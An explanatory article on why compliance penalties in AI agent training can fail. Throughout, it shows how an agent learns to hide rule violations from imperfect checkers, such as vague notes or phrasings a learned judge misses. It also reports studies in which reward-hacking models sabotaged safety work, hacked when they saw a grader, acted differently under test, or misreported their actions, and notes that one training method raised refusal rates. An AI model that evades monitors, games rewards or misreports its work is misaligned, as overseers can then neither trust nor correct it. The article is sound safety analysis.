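Before the penalty, the agent skips the check and the true value is 0.60. When the company sets the penalty for skipping to exactly the right amount, the true value falls to 0.39. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent no longer skips the check. The company has to rewrite the rule so that only a code from the customer counts.

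Skalse and colleagues recommend treating training on a learned reward as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, and validating that policy before deployment. A company that adds penalties one at a time would therefore re-evaluate the agent after each addition and look for harms that no penalty covers yet.

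## When violations go undetected

Most of the earlier calculations assumed that the company catches every skipped check. If it catches only some, the penalty also affects which violations the agent learns, because the agent is penalized less often for violations that are hard to see.

### The expected penalty

Let q be the probability that the company detects a violation. If the penalty is λ for a detected violation and zero for an undetected one, the average penalty per violation is qλ. The average reward per ticket is then 0.9 − qλ for skipping the identity check and 0.7 for performing it.

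Suppose the agent can skip the check either by leaving the verification field blank, which the company's software detects 90% of the time, or by filling it with a vague note, which the software detects 10% of the time. The agent closes 90% of tickets with either method.

| Procedure | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform the check | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skip it and leave the field blank | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.00 | −1.35 |
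| Skip it and write a vague note | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Any penalty above zero makes the vague note earn more reward than the blank field, but the agent has a reason to perform the check only if λ is above 2. At λ = 1, training therefore changes how the agent breaks the rule but does not make it comply.

The company's own figures would suggest that compliance had improved. If the agent starts by leaving the field blank on every ticket, the software reports 90 violations per 100 tickets. Once the agent has switched to vague notes, the software reports 10, a drop of 89%, even though the agent still skips every check.

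Hiding a violation often takes some effort, which helps a little. If the vague note closes only 85% of tickets, the agent switches to it when λ passes about 0.06 and to the real check when λ passes 1.5. Across the wide range between those values, the penalty still only leads the agent to hide its violations.

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in similar terms in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Offenders in his model weigh the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. If only this product matters, a heavy fine with few inspections deters as well as a light fine with many, and costs the state less because police and courts are expensive.

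Developers face the same temptation. Raising λ means editing one number, while better detection costs money. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. (That system exists to catch dangerous actions, and the 20% is not the cost of a training penalty.)

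Under group-relative training, raising the penalty weight λ may not make up for a low detection probability q. Suppose the agent makes four attempts per ticket, currently skips half its checks by writing a vague note, and faces q = 0.1. In 81% of groups the software detects nothing, so training favours skipping, which closes more tickets. In the other groups, dividing by the standard deviation keeps a detected violation's advantage from falling below −1.73, however large λ is. Even with an enormous λ, the overall push towards skipping is about 1.6 times as strong as the push towards checking. If the program subtracts the mean without dividing, a λ above 2 is enough to make training favour checking.

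Unlike a state, a developer can also ignore every case that nobody has examined. Suppose human reviewers read a random 2% of tickets and recognise 95% of the skipped checks they see. If the agent trains on all tickets, q is 0.019 and λ must exceed about 10.5. If it trains only on the tickets that the reviewers read, q is 0.95 and a λ of 0.22 is enough, but only 200 of every 10,000 tickets can be used for training.

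### False alarms

Higher penalties also punish mistakes by the checker. Let f be the probability that it flags a ticket on which the agent did everything right. Complying now earns 0.7 − fλ, so λ must exceed

0.2 / (q − f)

With a detection rate of q = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.02, the threshold for λ rises from 2 to 2.5. At λ = 2.5, false alarms reduce the reward for a compliant ticket by 0.05 on average. With f = 0.08, the threshold is 10, and the average reward for a compliant ticket falls to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the agent gets a higher reward by refusing every ticket. In this example, a workable penalty exists only if the false-alarm rate is less than about 78% of the detection rate.

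False alarms are especially a problem when violations are rare or well hidden. A false-alarm rate of 1% seems harmless when the checker catches 90% of violations, but if it catches only 1%, it is as likely to penalize compliant behavior as a violation, and no penalty works, however large.

A flag doesn't have to lead to a penalty. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to its staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm then causes some delay but need not affect the model's training.

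### Rule checks, learned judges and human audits

So far q has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on the agent's behavior, which training changes. A developer who measures a detection rate before training can't assume it will hold afterwards.

A deterministic rule check, such as a program that tests whether the verification field contains a code, has a q close to 1 for the violations it covers and 0 for all others. The agent can't change the result with careful wording. During training, though, agents tend to shift to violations the rule doesn't cover, as when the ticket agent entered the code itself. The rule engine in RLVP has this limitation, and so does any list of prohibited actions.

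A learned judge, usually another language model, can cover more violations, and could detect from the vague note that no check took place. But its mistakes depend on wording, which the agent controls. Suppose the agent has ten ways of phrasing the note, and the judge always flags the first nine but never the tenth. Before training, the agent uses all ten equally often, so the judge catches 90% of violations. With λ = 1, the first nine phrasings each earn −0.1 and the tenth earns 0.9. An agent that maximises its return will use the tenth every time, so the judge will no longer catch any violations.

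The judge may also miss violations because the people whose feedback trained it missed them. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the traditional method, in which developers collect human feedback and train a reward model on it. If the raters couldn't tell a real check from a convincing note, the reward model probably can't either. The short statements in OpenAI's rule-based rewards at least make it easier to see which ones a judge gets wrong.

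Human auditors can consider context that neither a program nor a judge has, such as a phone call to the customer. But their audits are slow and expensive, so they cover few tickets and often come late. If the company picks tickets at random, the agent can't reduce its chance of an audit. It can still affect what the auditor concludes, because the auditor reads records that the agent wrote.

Audits seem most useful for measuring how well the cheaper checks work. For instance, reviewers could regularly read 300 random tickets that the judge had passed. If they find no violations, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed tickets contain one, provided the reviewers can recognise violations. A sudden rise in the violations they find would show that the agent had started to exploit the judge, even if the judge's penalties were falling.

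Another option is to reward evidence of compliance. Suppose the agent gets an extra 0.3 when the system has logged a code from the customer's own email address. A real check produces this record 95% of the time and a shortcut 10% of the time. Checking then earns 0.985 on average and skipping earns 0.93, so a modest bonus is enough to make checking the better choice. The company no longer has to recognise every possible shortcut, but it must make the record hard to fake.

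Developers of language models may also find evidence of violations in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. But penalising the model based on what it writes there can make the reasoning less informative.

### What unpunished violations teach

A successful violation that nobody detects earns the full task reward, so training reinforces it. Researchers have investigated in several studies whether the model learns only that violation or something more general. In earlier work on reward tampering, Anthropic studied in a controlled setting how gaming a task's specification could develop into more worrying behaviour.

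In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave models facts about reward hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could hack. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

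The timing suggests that learning to hack changed more than the model's approach to coding tasks. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers chose hackable tasks and told the models about hacks in advance.

One mitigation, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions instead of the reward. Developers tell the model during training that the undesirable behaviour is what they want, and the model is then less likely to misbehave once that instruction is removed. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team reduced the wider misalignment with a method of this type. The violation still earns reward under this method, whereas a compliance penalty tries to remove any net gain in reward from it.

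A penalty with poor detection could leave much of the original problem in place. If the checker catches one hack in ten, the other nine still earn full reward. A developer can use the arithmetic above to work out whether hacking increases reward on average, but not whether nine rewarded hacks and one heavily penalised one would have the same wider effects as ten rewarded ones.

Outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's result because they had neither the weights of its Claude models nor the details of its training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the experiment outside Anthropic. The model learns about hacks from its prompt in one version and from extra training on synthetic documents in the other. The paper's claim is qualified, hence the "some" in its title.

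Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, by Qi and colleagues, found a narrower pattern. According to the commentary *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. They then simulated the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Hacker Opus also hacked in the simulation.

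On tests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and refused to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

The commentary contrasts this with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became immoral in general. In Hacker Opus, the bad behaviour spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks. The two experiments differ in the model, the training and the kind of misconduct, so we can't tell from them which of these determines how far the misconduct spreads.

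The narrower pattern is harder to detect, because an auditor who tests such a model only in ordinary conversation would find nothing wrong. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concedes that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. It says that reducing reward hacking in training is becoming harder.

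OpenAI has run into a related difficulty with its own tests. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour to what it thinks the evaluator wants. In a recent study, models that often reasoned this way about the evaluation respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong violation rate.

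### Training on good conduct

If rewarding misconduct on some tasks can make a model behave worse on others, rewarding good conduct might make it behave better. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with synthetic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation puts pressure on one of 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Criteria for each one describe what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid.

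One model trained on 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5% trait data. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The trait-trained model also did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In one example, someone who had lost the data from an enzyme experiment needed a report within 45 minutes. The baseline offered made-up values labelled as illustrative, while the trait-trained model advised against inventing numbers and suggested an honest, incomplete report.

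Two further comparisons help to explain the result:

- Another model received the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas trait training improved seven. The gains therefore came from what the reward measured, and the conversations alone weren't enough.
- A model whose 5% consisted entirely of health conversations did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large gain but still leaves the score well short of 1.

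The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used prompts derived from actual use of OpenAI's products. This figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

Trait training also made the model more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't be the whole explanation for its gains. The exact size of the remaining gain is uncertain because the prompts that neither model refuses may be easier.

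The model was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice. But the comparison model here had received no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

The main experiments don't compare trait training with a penalty for misconduct, and they don't test trait training on a model like Hacker Opus that has already learned to hack. They therefore don't show that rewarding good conduct works better than punishing bad conduct. The two methods are also more alike than they sound, because a bonus for good conduct works like a penalty for its absence, as with the bonus for a clean run.

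Each conversation in the trait data tests a particular trait and has its own grading criteria, so q should be much higher there than in a typical coding task, where the reward depends only on whether the tests pass. On this reading, the study suggests that grading a small part of training carefully can improve behaviour in the rest. A developer could test this directly by adding the same share of closely audited tasks with a compliance penalty.

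### OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such a training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and describes its recommendations as initial.

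Three of them concern the reward, as The Indian Express reports:

- Developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks. They can have AI agents clean up the training data, with manual review and quality checks as well.
- They should tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit or hack a training environment.
- They should keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't undermine the monitoring of that reasoning.

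The first recommendation removes opportunities for violations, while the second penalizes violations that still occur. Removing a flawed task doesn't depend on detecting violations, so it works even when q is low, but somebody has to find the flaw first. The third keeps one source of evidence out of the penalty so that it stays useful to monitors. OpenAI also recommends tamper-proof storage of what agents did, and live monitoring that catches a high proportion of misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover training but not deployment.

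These recommendations don't include measurements of how much a penalty from the grader reduces hacking, or how often it teaches the model a less visible hack instead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough. The same post discusses OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about the actions it had taken. An agent that misreports its actions also lowers q for any check that relies on its reports.

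OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says it also tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour as training proceeds. A falling number of flags is ambiguous, for the reason given at the start of this section, unless someone independently checks what the monitors miss.

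Later results from outside the company are encouraging. The start-up Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 hacked in 4.1% of cases, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low rates show that frequent reward hacking isn't inevitable in current models, at least in the forms Gray Swan can detect. But the companies use different data, environments and graders, so the figures can't show whether penalties, cleaner tasks or something else explains the differences.
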